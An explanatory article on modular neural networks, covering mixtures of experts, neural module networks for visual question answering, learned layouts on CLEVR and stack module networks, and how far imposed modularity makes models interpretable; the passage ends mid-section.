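# Imposed modularity in neural networks and what it has done for interpretability

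## What it means to build a neural network from modules

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network produces an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the right one, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. In a monolithic network, the designers set no internal boundaries, and any part may contribute to any computation. A modular neural network consists of smaller networks, called modules, each with its own parameters and a defined input and output.

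Researchers have proposed modular networks since the late 1980s, mostly to improve performance. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), names three main advantages: tasks can share skills without interfering with one another, existing modules can be combined in new ways, and a large model needs to run only some of its modules at a time. Another hope is that modularity will help with interpretability, the attempt to understand how a network arrives at its outputs, because people might be able to understand the modules one by one even if they cannot understand the whole network.

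### One question, four kinds of module

Take a picture with two dogs, one black and one brown, and the sentence "All the dogs are black." A monolithic network receives the pixels and the words and returns true or false. Between input and output lie a great many parameters, none of them with a label. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, break the same problem into steps:

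`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The expression reads from the inside out. An object detector first proposes rectangles in the picture that may contain an object. The find module gives each rectangle a probability of containing a dog. The filter module takes those probabilities and should keep only the black dogs. The count module turns each set of probabilities into a number, here 2 and 1. The equal module compares the two numbers and returns false.

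The layout is the choice of modules for a given input and the connections between them. An architecture that builds a different layout for each sentence from the same set of modules is called a neural module network. A person or a program has to supply the layout. For pictures, Subramanian and colleagues used layouts that people had written. For questions about text, they trained a parser, a network that translates the question into a layout.

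Usually the training data contain only pictures, sentences and correct final answers, with no labels for which rectangles hold dogs. This is called end-task supervision. Suppose the question is "How many black dogs are there?", the layout is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, and the picture has one black dog. If find returns only the black dog, and filter passes on whatever it receives, the answer is still 1. The loss is the same as if both modules had done their own jobs, so training does not favor the division of labor that the names suggest. Subramanian and colleagues observed a find module that was also doing filter's job in this way.

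### Experts and gates

The dog layout chains modules together, with the output of one feeding the next. The other common arrangement places modules side by side, gives them all the same input, and mixes their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $E_i(x)$ is the output of module $i$, usually called an expert, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight of that expert for this input. Another small network, called the router or gate, computes the weights by giving each expert a score and applying the softmax function to the scores. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

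The usual reference for this design is *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues. They credited the weighted sum to work from 1989 and 1990, but changed how the experts learn. Earlier systems compared the target $d$ with the blended output, using the error $\lVert d - \sum_i g_i E_i \rVert^2$. Each expert therefore learned to correct whatever error the others left, and a change in one expert changed what all the others had to learn. Jacobs and colleagues instead proposed the error $\sum_i g_i \lVert d - E_i \rVert^2$, which requires each expert to produce the whole answer alone.

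A small calculation shows the difference. Let the target be 10, and let two experts with equal weights output 4 and 16. The blend is exactly 10, so the old error is zero, although neither expert has computed anything a person would recognize as the answer. The new error is 36. Under the new rule an expert that does better than the weighted average on some case gains weight on that case, and one that does worse loses it, so that cases tend to settle with a single expert. (In their simulations Jacobs and colleagues used a logarithmic variant, which makes the best-fitting expert adapt fastest.)

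They tried the method on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, and different experts learned to handle different pairs without being told to. A mixture of four experts needed 1,124 passes through the data on average, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network of similar size, but both classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In every simulation, all but two or three experts ended with weights of practically zero. On many variations of a related vowel task, however, Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found better generalization. They also found that how the experts divided the work depended strongly on what information the gate received.

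In the plain sum, every expert runs on every input. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the sum sparse. Their router adds random noise to the scores, keeps the $k$ largest, and sets the rest to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, no noise and $k = 2$, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0, and the computer can skip the last two experts. A model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses on any one input. One of their language models had 4,096 experts with four active per input, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than that of models that used a similar amount of computation.

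A typical failure of sparse routing is that the router ends up sending every input to the same few experts. Experts that it favors early receive more training, improve faster, and so attract still more inputs. To prevent this, Shazeer and colleagues add a second loss that grows when the total weights the router gives each expert over a batch of examples are unequal. This loss keeps all the experts in use, but it does not affect whether the inputs that reach one expert have anything in common that a person could name.

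### Separate wiring and separate work

The word "modular" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. Structural modularity means that a network has many connections within each part and few or none between parts. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) describes the standard measure, $Q$, which is the share of all connections that fall within parts minus the share expected if the same number of connections were placed at random. Functional specialization means that each part handles one sub-problem that the other parts do not.

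Wiring a network as modules does not guarantee that they will specialize, because little in the training process forces them to. If two modules both receive the whole input and each is large enough, both can learn the whole task. If a thin connection runs between them, one can come to depend on results from the other. A layer that combines their outputs may compute much of the answer itself. Training only lowers the loss, and all of these solutions can reach a low loss.

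Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, measured this in a toy network of two densely wired modules. If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exists, the network's modularity is $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate ones. Even with $Q$ above 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections remain, the modules specialized only weakly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, used artificial tasks where the right division of labor was known. Their modular networks could represent that division and performed better with it, but training on the task alone did not find it.

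### Three ways to impose modularity, and one way it appears unasked

A designer can name each module's job in advance, as with find and filter. Pfeiffer and colleagues use the term "fixed routing" for choosing modules on this basis, and point out that it requires knowing which skills a task needs. Those skills are easy to list for questions about dogs, but nobody has such a list for most of what a language model does.

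A router can divide the work during training, as in mixtures of experts. The designer then chooses only the number and size of the experts, and a person has to work out afterwards what each one does, if it does any one thing. The router doesn't have to be a separate network. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) cut a layer of an image classifier into blocks and let through only the block that responds most strongly.

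Meta-learning is another approach, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. In the modular version, all the tasks share one set of modules. For each training task, an algorithm looks for an arrangement of modules that fits the task's few examples, then adjusts the modules so that the arrangements it has found work better. A module that helps with many tasks is improved by training on all of them. Researchers hope the modules will come to match the pieces that the tasks have in common, though here too the modules have no labels for what they do.

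All of these differ from modularity that arises in networks nobody divided. Early evidence for it was modest. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) removed many of the connections in small image classifiers, then compared the classifiers with copies whose weights had been shuffled. Every network trained on pictures of clothing split into clusters more cleanly than all 320 of its shuffled copies, but only one in ten of those trained on a harder set of photographs did, and the networks remained "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) made the same comparison with large image classifiers and found them reliably more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions.

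Those comparisons concern wiring, and more recent work on function has found much stronger results. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) located the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six language models. The tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

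The parts can be directions in the space of the neurons' joint activity, each involving many neurons, rather than sets of particular neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a double dissociation, a standard of proof from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. In one kind of recurrent network (a network that processes its input step by step), they found no dissociation between two unrelated tasks when they removed sets of neurons, with an index of separation of 0.00. When they removed directions instead, the index rose to as much as 0.47.

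Given these findings, imposed modularity has to offer more than separable parts, since an ordinary network may have them too. Its advantage is that the designer sets the boundaries before training, so anyone can locate a module without searching for it, whereas Han and colleagues needed thousands of measurements to find theirs.

### The architecture as explanation

Interpretability researchers now commonly sort their methods by this difference. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates post-hoc methods, which apply outside tools to a finished model, from intrinsic ones, which build transparency into the architecture and training. A typical post-hoc tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a combination of simpler features. It only approximates that activity,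 so the explanation can differ from what the model computes. Intrinsic methods are supposed to close this gap by making the explanation and the computation the same thing. The survey lists five design principles for them. One is explicit modularization, for which mixtures of experts are the main example. The others are operations with a clear mathematical meaning, internal variables tied to human concepts, representations that separate into independent subspaces, and sparsity that encourages a standard network to form parts of its own.

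For modular networks, the claim is that the layout, or the router's record of which experts ran, is itself the explanation, so no separate tool is needed after training. Gao and colleagues use causal necessity to separate intrinsic methods from post-hoc ones. A method counts as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path from input to output, so that modifying them changes the output. This criterion excludes explanations that run alongside the model. It does less to show that the components are interpretable, because neurons in a monolithic network also lie on that path. They largely acknowledge this, noting that structure does not guarantee clear meaning, that a component may remain polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated concepts), and that post-hoc tools remain useful for checking intrinsic designs.

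Whether the claim holds in a given case depends on three things that one can test.

Modular networks differ in how easily people can follow their steps. Someone outside the field can read the dog layout. A list of the four experts, out of thousands, that processed each word is a complete record of the routing, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Gao and colleagues note that evaluations mostly rely on proxies such as sparsity, which do not reliably track what people understand.

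Subramanian and colleagues use the term module-wise faithfulness for how well modules do the jobs they are named for. They measure it by comparing each module's output with what a human annotator would expect from its name and its place in the layout. The find module that returns only black dogs is readable but fails this test. If the modules have no names, someone has to propose a job for each one before its faithfulness can be checked.

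Another test is to remove or change a module and check whether this has the predicted effect. In `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, removing filter should raise the answer for the example picture from 1 to 2. If find already selects only the black dogs, the answer stays at 1. This test can also catch a fault that the comparison with annotators misses. Suppose find marks both dogs correctly, but count has access to the picture and has learned to pick out the black dogs itself. Find's output is then always correct, but blanking it doesn't change the answer. However, Béna and Goodman point to evidence from neuroscience that damaging one part at a time can give a misleading picture of what causes what, for instance when another part can take over.

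## Neural module networks: a separate network assembled for each question

In 2015, most networks that answered questions about pictures encoded the picture and the question as separate vectors, then used a classifier to pick an answer from the two. They applied the same computation to every question. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Module Networks*, pointed out that questions differ in how much processing they need. "Is this a truck?" requires one piece of information, while "How many objects are to the left of the toaster?" requires several steps. Questions also share parts, since "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both require finding a dog first. Their system therefore assembles a new network for each question from reusable modules.

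The system has two versions, with rather different results. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (November 2015) describes the first, whose modules are named attend, re-attend, combine, classify and measure. Andreas and colleagues changed some of the modules' names and several details of the design for the second version, which they presented at a computer vision conference in June 2016.

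### Five types of module

Before any module runs, an ordinary image network converts the picture into a grid of positions, with a vector of features at each position. The modules mostly exchange attention maps, which have one number for each grid position. The number should be high where the thing in question is. The final module outputs a label, meaning a probability for each possible answer.

| Module (name in the revision) | Input | Output | Computation |
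|---|---|---|---|
| attend (find) | image | attention | multiplies the features at each position by a weight vector and adds up the products |
| re-attend (transform) | attention | attention | two fully connected layers, with 32 units between them |
| combine | two attentions | attention | a convolution over the maps, then a nonlinear function |
| classify (describe) | image and attention | label | averages the image features, weighted by the map, then applies one fully connected layer |
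| measure | attention | label | converts the map alone into probabilities for answers |

Each type comes in many instances, one for each word it applies to. For example, `attend[dog]` and `attend[red]` do the same computation with different weights. `re-attend[above]` is meant to shift the high values upward, and `re-attend[not]` to move them away from where they were. `combine[and]` should keep the positions that are high in both maps, and `combine[except]` those that are high in the first and low in the second. `classify[color]` should give the color of the region that the map marks. The numbers in a map need not add up to 1, so a map can be empty or can mark several objects strongly. `measure` can therefore tell from the map whether something exists or how many there are.

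These input types rule out some ways for one module to take over another's work. Re-attend and measure never receive the picture, so `re-attend[above]` cannot find red shapes by itself. Classify receives the picture only as an average weighted by the map.

### From a question to a layout

The first version gets its layout from grammar alone. The Stanford Parser, an existing program, finds the grammatical relations between the words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. It also reduces words to their base forms, such as "kites" to "kite" and "were" to "be". The system keeps only the relations near the question word and drops words like "the". "What color is the truck?" becomes `color(truck)`, and a question about whether a circle is beside a square becomes `is(circle, next-to(square))`.

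Fixed rules then turn this expression into modules. Every leaf (a word with nothing below it) becomes an attend module. Every inner node becomes re-attend if it has one input and combine if it has two. The root becomes measure for yes/no questions and classify for all others. The truck question becomes `classify[color](attend[truck])`.

The parser drops much of a long question. "Where does the tabby cat watch a horse eating hay?" becomes `classify[where](attend[watch])`, which leaves out the cat, the horse and the hay. The system answered "pen" when the right answer was "barn". Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand and judged that 80–90% of the questions about simple properties were parsed correctly, but that parses of more complicated questions often included irrelevant words. For example, "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became `be(people, likely)`. In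 their survey *Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) considered the parser the bottleneck of the method, because it fixes the structure of the network and nothing later can correct its errors.

### One question from start to finish

For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the layout has five modules:

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

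The question comes from SHAPES, a dataset that Andreas and colleagues made for the purpose. Its pictures show colored shapes in a three-by-three grid, as He, in *Neural Module Networks for Visual Question Answering*, explains. Suppose a picture has a blue circle in the center, a red square directly above it and a red triangle in the bottom left corner. If every module does its job perfectly, and 1 stands for high attention and 0 for none, the two attend modules produce these maps:

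$$\text{red: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{circle: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

`re-attend[above]` receives only the circle map and moves its single high value up one row. `combine[and]` then compares the result with the red map and keeps what they have in common:

$$\text{above a circle: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{red and above a circle: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

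The red triangle has dropped out, since it isn't above the circle. `measure[is]` receives a non-empty map and gives "yes" a high probability. If the red square were in the bottom right corner instead, the last map would be all zeros and the answer would be "no". In a trained network the values are graded and messier, but the layout still specifies what each map should show, and a person can compare that with what the module produces.

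### Training on answers alone

The system learns from end-task supervision, so `attend[circle]` gets no direct training in recognizing circles. For each example, the system builds the network its question requires and adjusts the weights of all the modules in that network together. Andreas and colleagues call the module names "a notational convenience" because, before training, `attend[cat]` is no more a cat detector than a couch detector.

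The pressure to specialize comes from shared weights. All layouts that contain `attend[circle]` use the same copy of it. In slides for a talk, Andreas and colleagues pair the red-shape question with "What color is the shape right of a circle?". If `attend[circle]` marked squares, it would cause errors on both questions, and on every other question about circles. Marking circles is the one behavior that helps in all of these settings. (Some modules appear in far more questions than others, so the researchers used a training algorithm that adapts the size of the adjustments for each weight.)

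How well this works should depend on how varied the questions are. If two modules nearly always appear together, their shared contexts do little to determine which module does what. The SHAPES training questions use only 8 module instances in 164 different layouts of up to six modules, so each instance appears in many combinations. The other dataset, VQA, has questions about photographs and a much wider vocabulary. In the first version, its questions produced 1,995 instances and 66,549 layouts of up to four modules. In the revision, Andreas and colleagues had 877 instances and 51,138 layouts, and all words that occurred fewer than ten times shared a single instance.

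### The question encoder

The final answer depends on both the modules and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the question word by word. Andreas and colleagues give two reasons for adding the LSTM. First, the parser discards grammatical detail that can affect the answer. For example, "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both become `what(fly)`, but the expected answers are "kite" and "kites". Second, some answers are more likely than others whatever the picture shows. If the picture of a bear is unclear, "brown" is a reasonable guess for its color, but "green" is not.

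In the first version, the encoder produces its own probabilities for the answers. The system takes a geometric average of these and the modules' probabilities, with weights that depend on the picture and the question. The encoder and modules train together.

### Results on SHAPES and VQA

SHAPES has 244 questions, each paired with 64 pictures, and every answer is yes or no. The module network got 90.6% of the test questions right. A monolithic network that encoded the picture and the question got 65.3%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 63.0%. On questions that need five or six modules, the monolithic network did exactly as well as that strategy. This network was a weak baseline, however. In their slides, Andreas and colleagues also report 76.5% for a monolithic network with attention, which cuts the module network's lead from 25 points to 14.

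They also trained the system without any six-module questions, then tested it on them. It scored 89.7%, compared with 85.2% when it had trained on questions of all sizes. Six-module questions make up 13% of the 1,024 in the test set, so the difference is about six answers and is best read as a sign that leaving them out did no harm.

VQA is a far harder test of perception, with more than 200,000 photographs and three questions about each. The questions and answers come from people. The overall scores on the development part of the test, in percent, were:

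| System | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Question encoder alone, without the picture | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| Modules alone | 42.7 | 54.8 |
| Monolithic network with picture and question | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Same two-module layout for every question, plus encoder | – | 57.2 |
| Modules plus encoder | 54.8 | 58.0 |

In the first version, the modules on their own did worse than a network with no access to the pictures, but in the revision they did 5 points better than such a network. Andreas and colleagues had changed several things and do not say which of them mattered. One change put *classify* at the root of every VQA layout, even for yes/no questions. They had suspected that *measure* was overfitting, or fitting the training examples too closely to work well on new ones. But *measure* receives only an attention map, so a person could see its entire input, and this is no longer true once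 *classify* replaces it.

The comparison in the fourth row seems to me the most informative, though it gets little attention in either version. That system used attend followed by classify for every question, with the same weights each time, and left the wording of the question to the encoder. It came within 0.8 points of the full system. (Fine-tuning the image features added another 0.6 points to the full system.) Assembling a separate network for each question helped a great deal on SHAPES but very little on VQA. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of truly complex questions in VQA.

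The revised modules count poorly. On questions with a number as the answer, they scored 36.8% on their own, and the encoder alone scored 36.6% without any picture. One possible reason is that the classify module at the root averages image features, and the average over two dogs may look much like the features of one.

### Whether the layout still explains the answer

Suppose someone asks for the color of a polar bear. The modules find the bear and give "white" a probability of 0.6 and "brown" 0.4. The encoder, trained on many questions about bears, gives "white" 0.1 and "brown" 0.9. With equal weights, the geometric average is proportional to $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.24$ for "white" and $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.6$ for "brown". After rescaling, "brown" has a probability of about 0.71. The system therefore gives the wrong answer, even though the layout and attention map are right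 and the modules favor "white". The encoder can also make the final answer correct when the modules attend to the wrong part of the image, and the layout will then appear to explain an answer that it did not produce.

In the first version, a person could print the probabilities from the modules and from the encoder and see which set determined the answer. The revision makes this harder because it adds the encoder's vector to the root module's vector, then passes the sum through a nonlinear function and another layer. The root module no longer produces an answer, and there is no simple way to tell how much each part contributed to the final one. Even in the first version, joint training made the two parts depend on each other. On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, the modules alone scored 22.7% and the encoder alone 26.6%, but the two together scored 39.3%.

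Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, tested how much such systems owe to guessing. They divided the VQA data anew so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. "Tennis" is the most frequent answer to "What sport...?" in training, for instance, and "skiing" in the test. A system that reads its answers off the picture should lose little from this. These are some of their overall scores, in percent:

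| System | Original division | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 20.2 |
| Stacked attention (monolithic) | 55.9 | 26.9 |
| Neural module network | 54.8 | 29.6 |

The module network lost 25 points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the encoder may be responsible, because it can store the typical answers, but they did not test the modules without it. Their explanation is plausible, but removing the encoder might not have been enough, because `classify[color]` has its own weights for the word "color" and can use them to learn that "white" is a likely answer. The modules did help somewhat, since the network lost fewer points than the stacked attention network and overtook it. Non-modular designs had the same weakness. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, reports that large gaps remained even for the later transformer-based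 models LXMERT and UNITER.

So for VQA the layout is at best a partial explanation, because it describes only one of two routes from the question to the answer. The other route is an ordinary monolithic network.

### Learning to choose among layouts

In the 2015 system, a bad parse of the question produced a bad network. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, let the system consider several layouts and learn which to use. They called the result a dynamic neural module network.

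The parser still supplies the pieces, which for "What cities are in Georgia?" are the two fragments `find[city]` and `relate[in](lookup[Georgia])`. The `lookup` module directly selects a known entry in a database, and `relate` moves attention from one thing to others related to it. The system forms every non-empty subset of the fragments, joins the members of each subset with an `and` module, and adds one of two kinds of module on top. One kind describes what was found, and the other indicates whether anything was found. Two fragments have three non-empty subsets, so there are six candidate layouts.

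A small network then scores each candidate $z$ for the question $x$, using an LSTM's encoding of the question and a list of the modules in the candidate. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p(z \mid x)$. Scoring is cheap but running a full network on a picture is expensive, so during training the system draws a single layout at random according to these probabilities and runs only that one. The modules in it learn in the usual way. The scorer can't, because a random draw has no gradient, so Andreas and colleagues use a standard method from reinforcement learning, known as REINFORCE. It changes the scorer's parameters in the direction

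$$\nabla \log p(z \mid x)\cdot \log p(y \mid z, w)$$

where $w$ is the picture or database and $y$ the right answer. The second factor serves as the reward. If the chosen network gave the right answer a probability of 0.9, the reward is about −0.1, and if it gave 0.1, the reward is about −2.3. Every layout that the system tries is pushed down a little, but the bad ones are pushed down much harder, and the good ones gain by comparison.

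The reward depends only on the answer. A layout that misrepresents the question but tends to produce the right answer will be favored, so the layout is no longer a neutral record of the question's grammar. The parser limits the damage, since all the candidates come from its fragments. (*Learning to Reason* (2017) went further and predicted layouts without a parser.)

Some of the new modules are easier to trust than the old ones. The *and* module multiplies its input maps position by position and has no adjustable weights, so it can do nothing else. The *exists* module receives only the highest value in the map. Others became harder to read in one respect. The *find* module now applies a softmax, so its map adds up to 1 and can't be empty, even when the target is absent.

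The gain on VQA was small, from 58.7% to 59.4%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing system in the paper's table. The simplest layouts worked best there, with only `find`, `and` and `describe` modules. Learned layouts helped more on GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about geography that the system answers from a database. Accuracy rose from 51.7% with fixed layouts to 54.3%, a difference of about seven questions. Andreas and colleagues then made a version of GeoQA that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", where the layout determines the kind of answer. On that version, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.9%.

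For VQA they again let the question influence the answer directly, this time by adding a term computed from the question to one computed from the modules' output. Since the two terms are added for each answer, comparing them could show which contributed more, but the published results don't include this comparison.

### The evidence that people could read the modules

At the time, Andreas and colleagues offered examples. For the 2015 system, they printed the attention maps for two questions, "What color is his tie?" and the one about the red shape. Based on the second, they wrote that the color detectors and attention transformations "behave as expected" and that joint training "correctly allocates responsibilities among modules". They also printed ten questions with their layouts and answers; half the answers were wrong. The 2016 paper shows final attention maps for three questions about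 photographs. For two of them, the map covers the right region (an ear, a woman's clothing) and the answer is correct. For the third, the layout leaves out the verb and the answer is wrong.

Three maps cannot show how often a module does its job, and nobody had scored the maps against what a person would mark. The paper also observes that the maps tend to cover a broad window around the object. This improves accuracy on questions like "Where is the cat?", because the answer lies in the surroundings, but it makes the module names slightly less apt, since a find module that also marks the sofa is not finding just the cat. Monolithic networks with attention produced maps of this kind too. The module networks added names for the maps and a stated way of combining them, though on VQA there were seldom more than a couple of maps to combine.

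The layouts did help sort out mistakes. In slides on the 2016 system, Andreas and colleagues show it answering "What are some beaches in Florida?" with "yes". The layout has an exists module on top, which shows that the system treated this as a yes/no question, and they label the error "wrong parse". For "What beach city is there in Florida?" the layout looks sensible, but the system returned nothing. They label this error "wrong module behavior", which places the fault in the modules but doesn't identify which one failed.

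The early papers argued for modules mainly on the basis of accuracy, and described "predictable outputs" as a step toward building programs out of neural parts. It would be unfair to hold them to a standard they did not set themselves. Later researchers presented the same design as interpretable on similar evidence. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues found that researchers still judged the modules' outputs mostly by looking at examples, and set out to measure them systematically.

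## Learning how to arrange the modules

Dynamic module networks could choose among layouts, but a parser still supplied the pieces of those layouts. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) measured how often the parser failed. In a sample of 10,000 VQA questions, the parsing rules produced nothing usable for 7.8%, and the system fell back on a default network. In 10,000 questions from CLEVR, the dataset the paper introduced, the system fell back on the default for 28.9%. Over the next two years, researchers replaced the parser with networks that learn to produce layouts, and tested them mostly on CLEVR.

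### A dataset that comes with layouts

CLEVR has 100,000 computer-rendered pictures and about a million questions. Each picture shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colors. Software generates the questions from templates, and attaches to each one a program, a nested series of simple functions that yields the right answer when run on a list of the objects in the picture. For "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" the program is roughly:

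`query_color(unique(filter_shape[cube](relate[right](unique(filter_shape[sphere](scene))))))`

Here `scene` returns all the objects, `filter_shape` keeps those of one shape, `unique` picks out the one remaining object, and `relate` returns everything to the right of it. Simple rules can turn such a program into a layout, so the dataset supplies a correct layout for every training question.

The software also rejects questions with shortcuts, such as one that uses a sphere to identify a cube when the picture has only one cube. The answers are balanced, so a network without access to the picture gets about 12.5% of color questions right, the same as guessing among eight colors. People got 92.6% of the questions right.

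Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself", because a hand-written system with knowledge of the dataset's small world might do well. By early 2018 several networks scored above 98%. The scores below are therefore of historical interest, mainly for what researchers concluded from them.

### Predicting the layout as a sequence

In *Learning to Reason* (2017), Hu, Andreas and colleagues introduced End-to-End Module Networks, which treat layout prediction as a form of translation. One LSTM encodes the question, and another outputs module names one at a time. A layout is a tree, so they converted it to a sequence using reverse Polish notation, where each module comes after its inputs. `count(relocate(find))` becomes `find, relocate, count`, and `compare(find, relocate(find))` becomes `find, find, relocate, compare`. Each valid sequence corresponds to exactly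 one layout, and the network can search all valid layouts instead of a handful proposed by a parser.

Along with each module name, the second LSTM produces weights over the words of the question, and the module receives the weighted average of the word vectors as its instruction. If the question asks how many other things are the same size as the matte ball, find should receive mostly "matte ball" and relocate mostly "size". The original modules had separate parameters for each word, but now a single find module handles all words. A reader can see which words went to each module as well as its attention map. The root module also gives the answer without a separate question encoder that could override it.

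Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to copy expert layouts, which Hu and colleagues derived from CLEVR's programs, while the modules learn to answer the questions. In the second, the layout predictor no longer has expert layouts to copy and learns by REINFORCE, as in the dynamic module network. This time the system subtracts a running average of recent losses from the loss on each answer, so layouts become more probable when they do better than the recent average and less probable when they do worse.

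Training the system only to copy expert layouts gave 78.9% accuracy on CLEVR, and reinforcement learning raised this to 83.7%. The 2015 modules scored 72.1% with the same expert layouts. Without expert layouts, the new system reached only 69.0%, about the same as a monolithic network with attention (68.5%), and it did no better than chance on questions that compare a property of two objects. In this setting, the predictor has to find good layouts before the modules do anything useful, while the modules have to learn from layouts that are mostly wrong.

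The second stage, reinforcement learning, improved accuracy but made layouts correspond less closely to their questions. In one example, it added a filter module that did not correspond to anything in the question. The module cleared stray attention from an empty part of the picture before the final comparison. The layout was still readable, but part of it now served to correct another module's output.

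The modules could also share work in unexpected ways. Hu and colleagues named each module after its inputs, outputs and likely function, but noted that "we do not restrict its behavior during training". For one question about something to the right of a metallic red thing, find received the word "right" along with the description of the object. They suggest that find used the extra word to concentrate on the left half of the picture, since the object must have something to its right. This is a sensible way to search, but it goes beyond the function find was named for.

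### Modules that differ only by name

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) predicted layouts in much the same way but stopped designing modules for particular jobs. Every module with one input has the same architecture, a small stack of convolutional layers, whether its name is `filter_color[red]` or `count`. Modules with two inputs first merge them, then continue in the same way. Before training, single-input modules differ only in their random starting weights, so each module acquires its role only from where programs place it.

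This made the system easy to extend, since a new function needs no new design, and much more accurate. Trained with all 700,000 programs, it scored 96.9% on CLEVR, above the human figure. It still scored 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000. For these smaller sets, Johnson and colleagues first trained the program generator, then trained the modules on the layouts it predicted for all the questions, and finally tuned both together by reinforcement learning. CLEVR contains about 450,000 distinct programs, so the generator must have generalized beyond the ones it was trained on.

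The drawback was that a person could no longer read what the modules passed to each other. Each module outputs 128 grids of 14 by 14 numbers, 25,088 in all, and no grid has an assigned meaning. To see what the modules had learned, Johnson and colleagues computed how sensitive the answer scores were to each position in the last module's output, for a series of questions that grew by one module at a time. The resulting maps highlighted the correct objects. Swapping a single module, such as left for right or "and" for "or", changed both the map and the answer. They concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions".

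The swaps are better evidence than the maps, because they change a module and check the consequence. But there were only a few swaps, and a changed answer is compatible with many ways of dividing the work among modules. In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) pointed out another problem with the maps. The answer's sensitivity to a given point in the network depends on every module between that point and the answer. When they replaced a later color module with a size module, the map for an earlier module changed too, although the earlier module's output could not have changed.

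### Soft choices and a stack

All of these systems needed programs or expert layouts to work well on CLEVR, because a choice between modules is all or nothing, and the loss can't be used to work out how a slightly different choice would have turned out. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) replaced the choice with a weighted average of the modules' outputs.

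Their network works through a fixed number of time steps. At step $t$, a controller combines the encoded question with its own previous instruction into a vector $u_t$, and computes a weight for every module:

$$w^{(t)} = \text{softmax}(\text{MLP}(u_t))$$

MLP stands for a small ordinary network. The controller also weights the words of the question and averages their vectors into an instruction $c_t$. Every module then runs with this instruction, and the system averages the results using the module weights.

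Since there is no longer a tree to connect the modules, they need somewhere to leave their results. Hu and colleagues use a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one retrieved. Each slot $A_i$ holds an attention map, and a pointer $p$ has a 1 at the top slot and 0 elsewhere. To store a map $z$, a module moves the pointer up one slot and writes

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i(1-p_i) + z\,p_i$$

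which replaces the contents of the slot with the pointer and leaves the others alone. To retrieve a map, it reads $z = \sum_i A_i p_i$ and moves the pointer down.

If the controller puts all its weight on one module per step, the network can answer "How many objects are right of the blue object?" in three steps. Find stores a map of the blue object. Transform, with "right" as its instruction, retrieves that map and stores one that covers everything to the right. Answer retrieves the new map and scores the possible numbers. Any remaining steps go to NoOp, a module that does nothing. A question that compares two objects works the same way, except that Compare retrieves two maps from the stack.

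Early in training the weights are spread out. Each module then works on its own copy of the stack, and the system averages the copies:

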